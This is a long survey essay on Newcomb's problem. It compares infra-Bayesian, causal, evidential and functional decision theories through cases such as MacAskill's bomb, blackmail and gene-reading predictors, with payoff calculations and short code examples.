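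Suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change every round. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. A long run of wins on the first machine wouldn't change its choice, because that machine's probability could still be 0.3 in the next round.

When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent keeps their value as a constant in its calculations, so its later choices stay consistent with the plan it made at the start.

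In the Newcomb test, the visible box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy α read the agent's probability p of taking one box, and forecast one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + 1 − α. The expected payoff is

10[(2α − 1)p + 1 − α] + 1 − p,

which increases with p when α is above 0.55. The agent calculated the payoff for a range of policies and chose the best. Over 1,000 episodes its results matched the theoretical optimum, with one-boxing above 0.55 and two-boxing below.

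Aryal and colleagues describe this as "outperforming classical decision theory agents", but they did not run any such agents on the problem. They only discuss what causal and evidential agents would do, and they agree that an evidential agent would also take one box. The infra-Bayesian agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and no unknowns to guard against. It succeeded because it compared policies, and planning for the worst case played no part.

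They did compare it with Bayesian agents in a test without a predictor. One of two slot machines paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better machine could also cost the player 1,000. The table gives results for agents that always took the action with the highest estimate. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
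|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assuming 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assuming 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assuming 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong beliefs, but no better than one with correct beliefs. In mostly safe worlds, its caution raised its median regret about a hundredfold.

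### A predictor the learner does not understand

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Kosoy explained how an infra-Bayesian learner could handle repeated Newcomb without a model of how the predictor works. The learner can use the hypothesis that the predictor may forecast anything, but a false forecast leads to infinite reward. If the predictor is never wrong, no observation will contradict this hypothesis. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the forecast is right and an infinite amount if it is wrong, so its worst case is $1,000,000. The worst case for two-boxing is $1,000, so the learner takes one box. Kosoy and Appel later replaced the infinite reward with a formal way to represent a false forecast as impossible.

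The method requires that the agent's choice can prove the forecast false. This requirement can fail with Drescher's transparent boxes, where the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the million. If the predictor wrongly forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and the agent never gets the chance to prove it wrong. No policy can then guarantee more than $1,000, and a program that would take one box on seeing the million has no advantage over one that always takes both. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* covers repeated versions of the opaque and transparent problems, including noisy ones. It gives a sufficient condition for the best policy in the formal model to be the best in the original problem.

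According to Kosoy, the method does work if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. If the predictor wrongly forecasts two-boxing, it has to show the agent an empty box, and the agent can prove the forecast wrong by taking only that box. The contrarian, who takes only that box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full, is therefore guaranteed $1,001,000.

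## 2018 to 2026: whether the best program to write tells you what to do

Two-boxers can agree that a one-boxing program earns the most and still deny that this gives someone already facing the boxes a reason to take only one. Since 2018 the debate has mostly been about functional decision theory.

### What a causal decision theorist would submit

If you submit a program and the predictor reads it before filling the boxes, even causal decision theory recommends submitting one that one-boxes, because doing so causes the predictor to put in the million.

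In 2013 a LessWrong commenter reported asking a few two-boxers about this version. All of them said they would write a program that takes one box. The commenter didn't say how many people they asked or how they chose them. Even if only 60% of two-boxers would give this answer, five picked at random would all give it about 8% of the time. The answers also don't suggest that these people doubted two-boxing because, as another commenter replied, a follower of causal decision theory should say the same thing.

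The second commenter went on to consider a causal agent that can cheaply rewrite its own code at some time T. The new code can affect only forecasts that come after T, so the agent would write something like this:

```
def rewritten_agent(forecast_time):
    return "one box" if forecast_time > T else "two boxes"
```

Decision theorists have nicknamed the program that an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) would rewrite itself into "Son-of-CDT". Suppose a predictor examined the agent beforehand, foresaw the rewrite, and filled the boxes accordingly. The rewritten agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while an agent that had rewritten itself to take one box in every case would have received $1 million. So CDT recommends the most profitable program only when the predictor has not yet made its prediction.

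### Choosing an act and choosing code

Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, thinks that two-boxers are answering the wrong question. In his view, decision theory is about what source code you should be running, not what you should choose with an unpredictable free will. If a predictor has correctly foreseen that you will take both boxes, the big box is empty and taking both is the best you can do, but your mistake was being an agent whose code takes both boxes.

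Casper describes functional decision theory as the result of using causal decision theory to select the code you enter the game with. This description doesn't imply that a choice changes the past, because the code comes first and causes both the forecast and the choice.

One reader saw a regress in choosing your code, because your present code must make that choice, and earlier code must have chosen your present code. Another answered that you don't have to replace anything, because whether you take one box or both, your code will have been the kind that does so. That stops the regress, but it turns choosing code back into choosing an act. A two-boxer can agree that her act will reveal what kind of code she has and still say that the act can't put any money in the box.

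A supporter of theories like functional decision theory also objected to Casper's wording. If a being called Alpha rewarded only programs that pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and punished programs that reach the same choice by other reasoning, an alphabetical program would be the most useful one to have. But nobody would conclude that choosing alphabetically is rational. In this supporter's view, an agent facing Newcomb's problem works out which output of its existing code would lead to the best result, rather than choosing which code to have.

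Alpha is a problem for anyone who simply equates the rational program with the most profitable one. Yudkowsky's condition for a fair problem excludes Alpha, but defenders of functional decision theory still have to explain why the most profitable program in a fair problem is also the rational one.

### The designer, the learner and the program

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, argued in an online exchange that there is no sharp line between designing an agent and being one. The exchange was about counterfactual mugging, the game in which a predictor asks you for $100 after you lose a coin toss.

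The other participant held that someone facing a perfect predictor has nothing left to choose. The predictor already knows what she will do, including how she will respond to any advice, so advising her to pay is pointless. The participant saw her designer as being in a different position, like the author of a computer game containing a predictor that can foresee what the characters will do but not what the author will do.

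Demski suggested writing some simple agents and a predictor that simulates them perfectly, then letting them play Newcomb's problem. The agents that take one box will earn more than those that take both. The other participant agreed with this, and that a designer should therefore build one-boxers, but replied that "you don't get to design yourself".

Demski answered that a chain of decisions leads up to the act. A person has an idea and writes a learning program, the program learns a strategy, and the strategy calculates what to do. The reasoning that favors one-boxing could happen at any of these stages. For a human, the chain also includes evolution, upbringing and schooling. Demski sees no special point at which real choice stops. The predictor receives the finished design, so it has in effect predicted the designer as well.

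The other participant thought this confirmed that nobody in the chain has a choice, since no other output was ever possible. Demski replied that the agent *is* the calculation that produces the output, that nothing outside it forces the output, and that a different calculation might have produced a different act.

Demski has the better argument on this point. Deliberation can be useful even when its result is predictable. A chess program's next move is fully determined, but the program finds a good move only by comparing moves. It would play badly if it skipped the comparison because the result was already fixed.

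It doesn't follow that an agent should compare its options the way its designer would. A causal decision theorist can point to the moment in Demski's chain when the predictor reads the code. Only decisions made before that moment affect what goes into the box. Demski's chain shows that the program makes a choice just as the designer does, but their choices still have different effects.

### Schwarz's two measures of success

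Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) presents objections he first made as a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He distinguishes two ways of measuring how well an agent does. One compares what different agents get when they face the same choice. The other also counts how likely each agent is to face that choice.

Schwarz's main example is blackmail. Someone can ruin you by revealing a secret and demands $1 to keep quiet. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and seldom threatens people who won't. You know you will never be in such a situation again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because the blackmailer has already threatened you and not being blackmailed is no longer one of your options.

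Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that the blackmailer predicts correctly with probability r. She threatens you only if she predicts that you will pay the $1 she demands. The policy of paying then costs r dollars on average, and the policy of refusing costs 1,000,000(1 − r) dollars. Refusing is the better policy only if r exceeds about 0.999999, so she must wrongly threaten fewer than about one refuser in a million. But once she has threatened you, refusing costs $999,999 more than paying, however accurate her predictions are.

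A reader defended refusing by suggesting that the "you" in the story might be a hypothetical person the blackmailer is considering. If that person refuses, the blackmailer probably never makes the threat. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

He accepts that the second measure is right for an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its whole life. He even grants that purely selfish agents might do better in a world like ours if they followed functional decision theory. But an engineer would choose differently in a world where someone punishes agents for using that theory.

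An engineer can also change what the agent wants. Schwarz imagines a woman and her clone under arrest. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish causal agent confesses. Now suppose the woman cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve two years in total if she stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Staying silent is never worse, so causal decision theory now permits it, and recommends it if there is any chance that the clone stays silent.

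Schwarz would build an agent that follows causal decision theory and cares about other people. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks situations like that almost never arise. An engineer who expected such situations could make the agent dislike taking both boxes more than it values $1,000. This would work much like the contract that fines Everitt and colleagues' causal agent for two-boxing. The agent would earn the million, but it would no longer care only about money, the one goal stated in the original problem.

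Schwarz also doubts that functional decision theory always gives the engineer's answer. In his case Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under the theory, he should have children. An engineer who could program only the son would have him not have children, since the father has already made his choice. The theory's recommendation makes sense only for an engineer who sets both men's decisions together.

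### The bomb in the left-hand box

The best-known case of this kind comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but may hold a bomb that would burn you slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict your choice. She put the bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that you would take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. You can see the bomb in the left-hand box, and she left a note explaining that she predicted you would take the right-hand one. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect anyone else or any later prediction.

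Suppose that dying this way is as bad for you as losing $10 million. The probability of an error is 10⁻²⁴. The costs are:

| | Expected cost of the policy, before the prediction | Cost of the act, after reading the note |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $10,000,000 × 10⁻²⁴ = $10⁻¹⁷ | $10,000,000 |
| Take Right | $100 | $100 |

A policy of taking Left costs almost nothing, and Casper points out that it is the better policy unless you value your life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But once you have read the note, taking Left is worse by $9,999,900. Functional decision theory still recommends Left at that point, while causal and evidential decision theory recommend Right.

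MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain what situation you are in and what each act will bring, you should choose the act with the highest payoff. In this case no uncertainty remains, so he sees no need for expected utility.

Demski replied that this is like criticizing a betting strategy because it sometimes loses. Among a trillion trillion people who would take Left, about one would find a bomb and die. Among the same number who would take Right, nearly all would find a bomb and pay $100. Demski thinks anyone who states a decision problem should explain how agents get into it, then judge each policy by how it does over the whole process. MacAskill can answer that you are choosing only for yourself, with the bomb already in front of you.

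He also objects to judging choices by the probabilities you had before you learned anything. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tasted both and preferred hummus. By your earlier beliefs, avocado is the better choice, yet you should obviously take the hummus. Demski answered that a policy can depend on what you learn. Even by your earlier beliefs, "take whichever one I turn out to like" is better than "always take avocado".

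This resolves the sandwich example. The bomb example is different because what you lose depends on what you would do if you saw the bomb, even if you never see it.

As one commenter noticed, however, the story doesn't specify what the simulated person sees. There are four policies, since you might see a bomb or an empty box, and their ranking depends on which sight the predictor simulated:

| On seeing a bomb | On seeing no bomb | Expected cost if she simulated "no bomb" | Expected cost if she simulated "bomb" |
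|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Left | $10⁻²² | about $100 |
| Left | Left | $10⁻¹⁷ | $10⁻¹⁷ |
| Right | Right | $100 | $100 |
| Left | Right | about $10,000,000 | about $100 |

If the predictor simulated someone who sees no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when it is safe and Right when it isn't, so the best policy and the best act agree. They disagree again if the predictor simulated someone who sees the bomb. In that case, as in Aaronson's argument, you might be the simulation, which could give even a causal agent a reason to take Left if the agent cares what happens to the real person.

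### Good dispositions and rational acts

MacAskill proposes judging acts and dispositions separately, each by its causal effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though being cooperative is the right disposition, for instance if others can tell what you are like and choose their partners accordingly. On this view, functional and causal decision theory are not rivals, because they evaluate different things.

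MacAskill compares the difference to chess. Checkmate decides who wins, but a player who thought only about checkmate would lose to one who followed rules of thumb about openings and the value of the pieces. He expects the best program for a real agent to consist largely of such rules. The program would depend on the agent's world and computing power, and it would not look much like any standard decision theory.

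*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay from June 2026, makes the separation stricter. It argues that decision theories are about which acts are rational, and that how to program an AI is a separate subject. In its main new example, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor that is 99.9% accurate wakes you only if it predicts that you will cut off your own leg thirty years later, for no benefit. Before the prediction, being willing to do this is the better policy as long as the harm of losing the leg is less than about 99.9% of the value of waking up. Thirty years later, you are certain to be awake already, and cutting off your leg has no effect on that.

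The essay also rejects the argument that functional decision theory must be right because it gets the most utility. Causal decision theory does best if you count the utility an act causes, and evidential decision theory does best if you count the utility you should expect on learning of the act. In a problem like Newcomb's Revenge, two-boxers end up richer. Each side therefore needs a reason for its measure of utility that doesn't already assume its theory.

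One critic complained that the essay was trying to win the argument by definition. The complaint has some force, because restricting decision theory to acts doesn't show that policies are irrelevant to which acts are rational. But supporters of functional decision theory also have to explain why the fact that a disposition is beneficial is a reason to perform an act that isn't.

### Separate points for the policy and the act

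MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw the distinction as a diagram. A causal graph has a point, or node, for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. In a simplified version of their graph for Newcomb's problem, the policy has a node of its own:

```
policy → act        → payoff
policy → prediction → payoff
```

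Each theory calculates expected utility by changing or learning something in this graph. Writing do(...) for setting a variable from outside, which cuts the arrows leading into it, the three calculations are:

- Causal decision theory: E[U | do(act), observations]
- Evidential decision theory: E[U | act, observations]
- Functional decision theory: E[U | do(policy)]

Setting the act removes the causal arrow from the policy to the act, so the prediction doesn't change and two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing. Learning the act gives evidence about the policy and therefore about the prediction. Setting the policy changes both the act and the prediction.

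You could estimate the first and third values with two experiments. To measure what the run-time override in Millidge's code would earn, you wait until the predictor has filled the boxes and then assign each participant an act at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. The two-boxers will average $1,000 more. To measure what a submitted program would earn, you assign each participant a policy before the prediction. If the predictor is accurate, the one-boxers will average far more.

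In the transparent version, the prediction also affects what the agent sees, so there is another arrow from the prediction to the act. An agent that sets its policy but still takes the full box as given will take both boxes. To take one box there, it must also ignore what it has seen when it compares policies. MacDermott and colleagues call this combination updateless, and apply it to each kind of theory:

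| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Functional, but using observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

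The fourth row shows that an agent can one-box in both versions of Newcomb's problem by considering only ordinary causes. Those causes don't give it a reason to cooperate with its twin, because changing its own policy doesn't physically change the twin's. Functional decision theory treats both policies as results of the same source code, so changing what the code does changes them together. MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how an agent would discover such logical connections by experiment.

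Sjölander also gives the decision theory and the act separate nodes, and then asks which theory a government should teach its citizens. Let x be the small prize, z the large one, and Δ the amount by which teaching causal instead of evidential decision theory raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. If the causal citizens take both boxes and the evidential ones take one, the causal citizens' average lead is

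x − zΔ.

With the usual prizes, causal decision theory is the better theory to teach only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor uses only age and schooling, and the lessons don't affect its forecasts, Δ is zero and the causal citizens each get $1,000 more. If the predictor can detect which theory people have learned, Δ may be close to one, and the evidential citizens each get nearly $1,000,000 more.

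This gives a policymaker a clear answer, but a citizen already facing the boxes is not deciding what to teach. The graphs let the two sides state exactly where they disagree. They don't show whether a person about to act should think of herself as setting the act or the policy.

### A theory of commitment

One proposal is to accept that these are different questions and give the second its own name. Decision theory would study which acts are rational, while commitment theory would study which commitments an agent should make in advance, including commitments to act irrationally later.

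Everyone agrees that you should commit to refusing blackmail if you can do it before a reliable blackmailer decides whether to threaten you. The proposal extends this to a single "great commitment", made as soon as possible, to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent who has made it will behave much like a follower of functional decision theory. She will take one box from transparent Newcomb predictors, and in the bomb case she will take Left and burn. In taking Left, she is keeping a commitment that was very likely to benefit her, and she has been extraordinarily unlucky. One can accept this without calling her act rational or claiming that it changes the past.

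Cole Wyeth makes a similar division in *what makes a theory of intelligence useful*. Action theory is about the best action, and policy theory is about the best policy when the environment may read that policy directly. Agent theory is about how best to build a physical agent, which also involves limits on computing power.

The proposal makes the behavior easier to understand, but the commitment has to be real. Another writer on Newcomb's problem points out that saying "I pre-commit" doesn't bind anyone, and that a person who really had removed the option of two-boxing would have no decision left to make. The proposal's defender compares the commitment to resolving to get up early, which often works, but accepts that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a resolution in front of a bomb.

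The proposal's defender also goes too far in considering the great commitment good by definition. A causal decision theorist has reason to commit herself only where the commitment can still affect a forecast. If a predictor scanned her last year and has already filled the boxes, she calculates that committing now to take one box will cost her $1,000. So, like Son-of-CDT, she will exclude last year's forecast from her commitment. The defender answers that nobody has been predicting us in enough detail for this to matter. That is probably true for most people, but it is a fact about our world, not part of the definition, and a program whose code a predictor has already read can't rely on it.

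### Can the two questions be kept apart?

Demski thinks that separate theories for acts and policies fail because they can set the parts of an agent against each other. He regards an agent as a collection of decisions that serve a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't put those decisions in conflict.

MacDermott and colleagues calculate that in the transparent version, with 99% accuracy, a causal or evidential agent expects $11,000. If it could bind itself beforehand to take one box on seeing the million, it would expect $990,010, so it would pay up to $979,010 for the commitment. But after seeing the million, it would pay up to $1,000 to be released from it. An updateless agent would have no reason to pay for either the commitment or the release.

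Demski also notes that an agent using causal decision theory to choose a procedure for future problems will often choose a different theory, while an agent using an updateless theory will generally choose the same one again. He takes this as a sign that the best procedure, the best policy and the best act should agree.

Defenders of the division can reply that people often have good reason to bind their future selves. Someone may lock away a box of cookies in the morning and reasonably want one in the evening. One commenter on the 2026 essay called it wishful thinking to assume that a correct theory of rationality must be consistent over time. MacAskill's bomb is meant to show that making earlier and later decisions agree can have drawbacks, as letting them disagree does.

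Updateless agents can also disagree. The theory doesn't specify which beliefs they should start from, so two agents with different starting beliefs could follow different policies, each best by its own agent's standard.

Demski allows that an agent may care only about the world that turns out to be real. In counterfactual mugging, such an agent could refuse to pay $100 after losing the toss, because it doesn't care how it would have fared if the coin had landed the other way. Refusing would not work against its purpose, since that purpose depended on how the coin landed.

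## 2019 to 2026: when the predictor runs something only similar to you

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends one-boxing when the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's own decision procedure. A real predictor might have only a rough model of the agent, or might know just one fact about it that correlates with its choice. FDT can give opposite advice about two equally accurate predictors, and since 2019 its critics have asked how it distinguishes between them.

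### A program and a gene

Many statements of Newcomb's problem don't specify the predictor's method. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, quotes a version by Sobel in which a psychologist has forecast 200 people's choices and been wrong once. He may know of a gene that determines your choice, or he may have studied your childhood or your responses to inkblots. Unlike an evidential decision theorist, a follower of FDT needs to know which method the psychologist used.

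Compare two predictors, each of which is right 99% of the time. One evaluates your program. The other tests you for a gene that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack, and fills the opaque box if it finds the gene. Let q be the probability that you have it. FDT values your options as follows:

| | Predictor evaluates your program | Predictor reads your genes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $1,000,000q |
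| Two boxes | $11,000 | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |

If your program returned a different choice, an accurate evaluation of it would return that choice too, so the forecast would change with it. Your genes would stay the same whatever you chose, so if the forecast were based on them, two-boxing would be worth $1,000 more.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with two distant calculators, which give the same answer to the same sum, as Altair's ancient machines do. If one sometimes makes mistakes, the connection is weaker but doesn't disappear. Both calculators also happen to be pink, but if the owner of one had bought a green calculator instead, the other would still be pink.

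They also use a test that doesn't depend on FDT. A causal decision theorist will sign a contract to take one box if the predictor hasn't read her program yet. But she won't sign if the predictor is going to read her genes instead, because signing can't change them.

A program can have something like a gene too:

```
# made by Acme
def G():
    return "one box"
```

Suppose 99% of Acme's programs take both boxes, and the predictor reads only the first line. Rewriting G's last line changes what G does but not the prediction.

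### Scots, English and everything in between

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill points out that most ways of predicting people resemble the gene test. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor knows only your nationality. Perhaps it has painted the $1,000 box green and expects you to take it because green is your favorite color. FDT would then recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, including those with the predictors that Neal thinks people could build today. But the intuition in favor of one-boxing was supposed to support FDT, and MacAskill doubts that this intuition depends on how the predictor works.

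Several commenters accepted that FDT recommends two-boxing here and thought the recommendation was correct. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for no English person, an English person can't get the million and loses $1,000 by taking only one box. A Scot who understands the method can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

Abram Demski suggested that even nationality might not be fully independent of your choice. Suppose that a tenth of all Scots, including you, take both boxes partly because of a fairy tale they read as children. If you had chosen differently, perhaps they would have too. Their switch would change the forecast only if Scots were almost evenly divided. For example, if 53% of Scots take both boxes, the figure would fall to 43% if that tenth switched, and a predictor that goes by the majority would fill the box.

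MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. Suppose a physical process makes you likely to take one box and also mechanically causes the million to be in the opaque box. FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose someone examines the process, sees that it will make you take one box, and puts in the million for that reason. FDT presumably recommends one-boxing, although the process still leads to the same choice and the same money. There are many cases in between, such as one in which the observer only partly understands what she is doing. Somewhere along this series, a tiny change must reverse the advice.

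Commenters replied that every theory that picks the best option has such switching points. If a hotel keeps raising its price by a cent, you will eventually book the one next door. At that point the two hotels are almost equally good, so the wrong choice costs you about a cent. But if a forecast depends on your choice either completely or not at all, one-boxing goes from $1,000 worse to almost $1,000,000 better in a single step. The comparison with hotels works only if the dependence, or the agent's confidence in it, can increase gradually.

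### Two calculators

MacAskill's more basic objection is that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 2, the ordinary calculator shows 4 and the foreign one shows −4.

If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then negates it, which is a different algorithm. If people in the foreign country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. Nothing inside the calculators determines which description is right. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor has run your algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, also depends on how you interpret the predictor's outputs.

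If two processes run the same algorithm whenever some scheme translates one into the other, far too many processes might qualify. MacAskill supposes that some part of the US economy happens to match an agent's algorithm. The agent would then have to imagine a different economy when it imagined choosing differently.

One commenter replied that the two calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning a consistent relabeling turns one into the other. If the ordinary calculator answers the sum x with f(x) and the foreign one answers it with g(x), then g(x) = −f(x) for every x. Likewise, it makes no difference if your simulation answers in French.

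The rule for filling the boxes also limits how much the interpretation of the machine's output matters. Suppose the predictor's machine prints −1 for people it expects to take one box, and the predictor fills the box when the machine prints −1. You want it to print −1, whatever anyone takes the minus sign to mean. It is more important whether the machine would have printed something else if your program had been different.

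We can't answer that question by relabeling alone. A program that always returns "one box" matches a lamp that is always on if "on" stands for "one box", but rewriting the program would not turn off the lamp.

### What would a similar program have returned?

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the June 2026 essay, argues that the problem is worse when the predictor's model merely resembles the agent, as your brother resembles you or one version of an AI model resembles the next. FDT's advice then depends on whether the similar algorithm would also have given a different answer if yours had. But a fixed algorithm can't return a different answer for the same input, and the essay identifies no fact about what other functions would return in that impossible situation. It concludes that FDT gives no advice in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

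The difficulty is easy to see in code. Here is an agent, along with a predictor's simplified model of it:

```
def agent():
    if wants_million() and not in_a_hurry(): return "one box"
    return "two boxes"

def model():
    if wants_million(): return "one box"
    return "two boxes"
```

Suppose that the agent wants the million and isn't in a hurry, so both functions return "one box". What would `model` have returned if `agent` had returned "two boxes"? That depends on why `agent` would have done so, which the question doesn't specify. If the agent had not wanted the million, both functions would have returned "two boxes". If the agent had been in a hurry, `agent` would have returned "two boxes" and `model` would have returned "one box".

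In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017), who support FDT, acknowledge that nobody yet has a full theory of similarity between algorithms. They still think that a decent but imperfect approximation of you should vary with your choice.

If the agent instead used statistics, comparing how much money it would expect to have if it learned that its algorithm takes one box or two, it would take one box even when the predictor uses a gene test. FDT was meant to avoid that advice. With a test that is 99.9% accurate, the agent would expect $999,000 for one box and $2,000 for two.

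The June essay also considers counting only correlations with other algorithms, since a gene isn't an algorithm. But suppose an algorithm checks whether you have a certain harmless lesion and, if you do, damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. Smoking is then evidence of what the algorithm has done, so if you followed this rule you would give up smoking, although that wouldn't improve your health.

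In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek resolves part of the difficulty by distinguishing two meanings of "if the agent's algorithm had returned two boxes". "The agent's algorithm" can refer to the particular function that the agent runs, which could not have returned anything else, or to whatever function the agent would have been running, which might have been a different one. The second meaning describes a possible situation, and it suits most people, who don't know exactly what algorithm they follow. It may not suit an AI that can read its own source code.

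On this second meaning, a predictor who had studied a different agent would have built a different model. But you still have to specify how the agent would have differed, and the code above shows that this choice can determine the forecast.

Demski argued that causal decision theory has a similar problem, because physics is mathematics too. Another commenter replied that you can define what a physical system would do if its state suddenly changed, even though the change would violate the laws of physics. Demski then withdrew the argument.

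### Pragmatic FDT

A reply from July 2026, called pragmatic FDT, doesn't try to define when two algorithms are the same. The agent takes a resemblance into account only if it can find it, check it and gain from it. It follows four steps:

1. Work out which act causal decision theory recommends, and what that act is worth.
2. Search for a relabeling that matches the agent's own policy to some process in the world, such as the predictor's model.
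3. For each match, find the policy that would be best if choosing it also set the outputs of the other process. Weight the result by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assume that the process ignores the choice.
4. Adopt the best such policy if it is worth more than the causal act. If none is, perform the causal act.

Engineers already know many ways to check whether two programs give the same answers. The same code normally does so on two computers, and two sorting programs can produce the same list by different methods. An agent that can't see inside a process can test it on many inputs, looking for one where their answers differ. Sometimes the agent can prove that the answers match, as two differently written FairBots do.

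The match can also be partial. Thermostats from rival companies may have no circuits in common, but both turn on the heating when the room gets cold. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022) makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma. To cooperate with you for the right reason, another player needs to share only your decision algorithm, which is much smaller than your whole mind, so the two of you could still draw completely different pictures.

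Before trusting a predictor, an agent should look for trials that randomly assigned policies to people before the predictor made its forecasts. In such a trial, a predictor that simulates people will have forecast the assigned policies, but one that reads their genes will not, however good its record outside the trial. An agent following pragmatic FDT therefore takes one box if the predictor simulates people and both boxes if it reads their genes.

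The proposal also considers a human judge who has a good sense of people but no detailed model of them. The agent would like to take one box only if the judge is perceptive enough to foresee it, but it has no easy way to convey this. According to the proposal, the agent will usually take both boxes, and the judge will usually foresee that.

### How much resemblance is enough?

That last recommendation is hard to reconcile with the usual prizes. Let m be the probability that the prediction tracks your policy, so that it would be "one box" if you were going to take one and "two boxes" if you were going to take both. Otherwise the prediction is fixed, and the box is full with probability q whatever you do. The expected values in dollars are:

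- One box: 1,000,000m + 1,000,000q(1 − m)
- Two boxes: 1,000,000q(1 − m) + 1,000

The term containing q is the same in both, so one-boxing is better when

1,000,000m > 1,000,

that is, when m exceeds 0.001. A judge with any real insight into people would surely meet this condition, so the agent should take one box. Two-boxing makes more sense with closer prizes. The June essay puts $2,000 in the uncertain box instead of $1,000,000. One-boxing is then better only if m exceeds one half, and a shrewd judge may well fall short of that.

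The probability m differs from accuracy. The table compares three predictors using the usual prizes. The rough model tracks your policy a tenth of the time and otherwise tosses a coin.

| Predictor | Accuracy | m | Advantage of one box under FDT | Advantage of one box under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect simulator | 100% | 1 | $999,000 | $999,000 |
| Gene reader | 99.9% | 0 | −$1,000 | $997,000 |
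| Rough model | 55% | 0.1 | $99,000 | $99,000 |

FDT therefore recommends one-boxing against a predictor that is right 55% of the time and two-boxing against one that is right 99.9% of the time. If a predictor tosses a coin whenever it doesn't track you, its accuracy is (1 + m)/2. At m = 0.001 the accuracy is 0.5005, the same threshold as in evidential decision theory.

The low threshold also means that, with a million dollars at stake, the advice to take both boxes when the predictor reads your genes holds only if you are almost certain that it isn't simulating you. If you think there is a 1% chance that it secretly is, one-boxing is worth $9,000 more on average than two-boxing.

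The agent has to recalculate the value of two-boxing from the first step before comparing it with the value of one-boxing. Suppose q is one half and m is 0.0015. Causal decision theory values two-boxing at $501,000 because it assumes that the forecast never tracks the agent. One-boxing is worth $500,750, so an agent that simply compares these numbers will take both boxes. But the one-boxing figure allows for a small chance of tracking, and allowing for the same chance reduces the value of two-boxing to $500,250, which makes one-boxing $500 better.

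### Which objections remain

Pragmatic FDT handles the calculators well, since a relabeling that reverses the signs is easy to find and test. It also explains why an agent can ignore the US economy. Nobody has found a match between the economy and a person's decisions, let alone a way to benefit from one.

MacAskill's objection to abrupt changes is also much weaker here. The advice still switches at m = 0.001, but the two choices are equally good there, as the two hotels are. At m = 0.00101, taking the wrong number of boxes costs only $10. The advice may switch back at the other extreme if the agent can tell when it is in a simulation and takes both boxes only in reality.

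The proposal doesn't answer MacAskill's complaint about FDT's motivation. If you one-box in the original problem because one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers, you will also want to one-box when the predictor reads genes, since one-boxers end up richer there too. The proposal also defends FDT's choice in the bomb case, so it still conflicts with Guaranteed Payoffs.

An agent may fail to find a match that exists, in which case it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The proposal allows this because an agent that assumed it could find every match could run into contradictions. For instance, a match might exist only if the agent can't find it.

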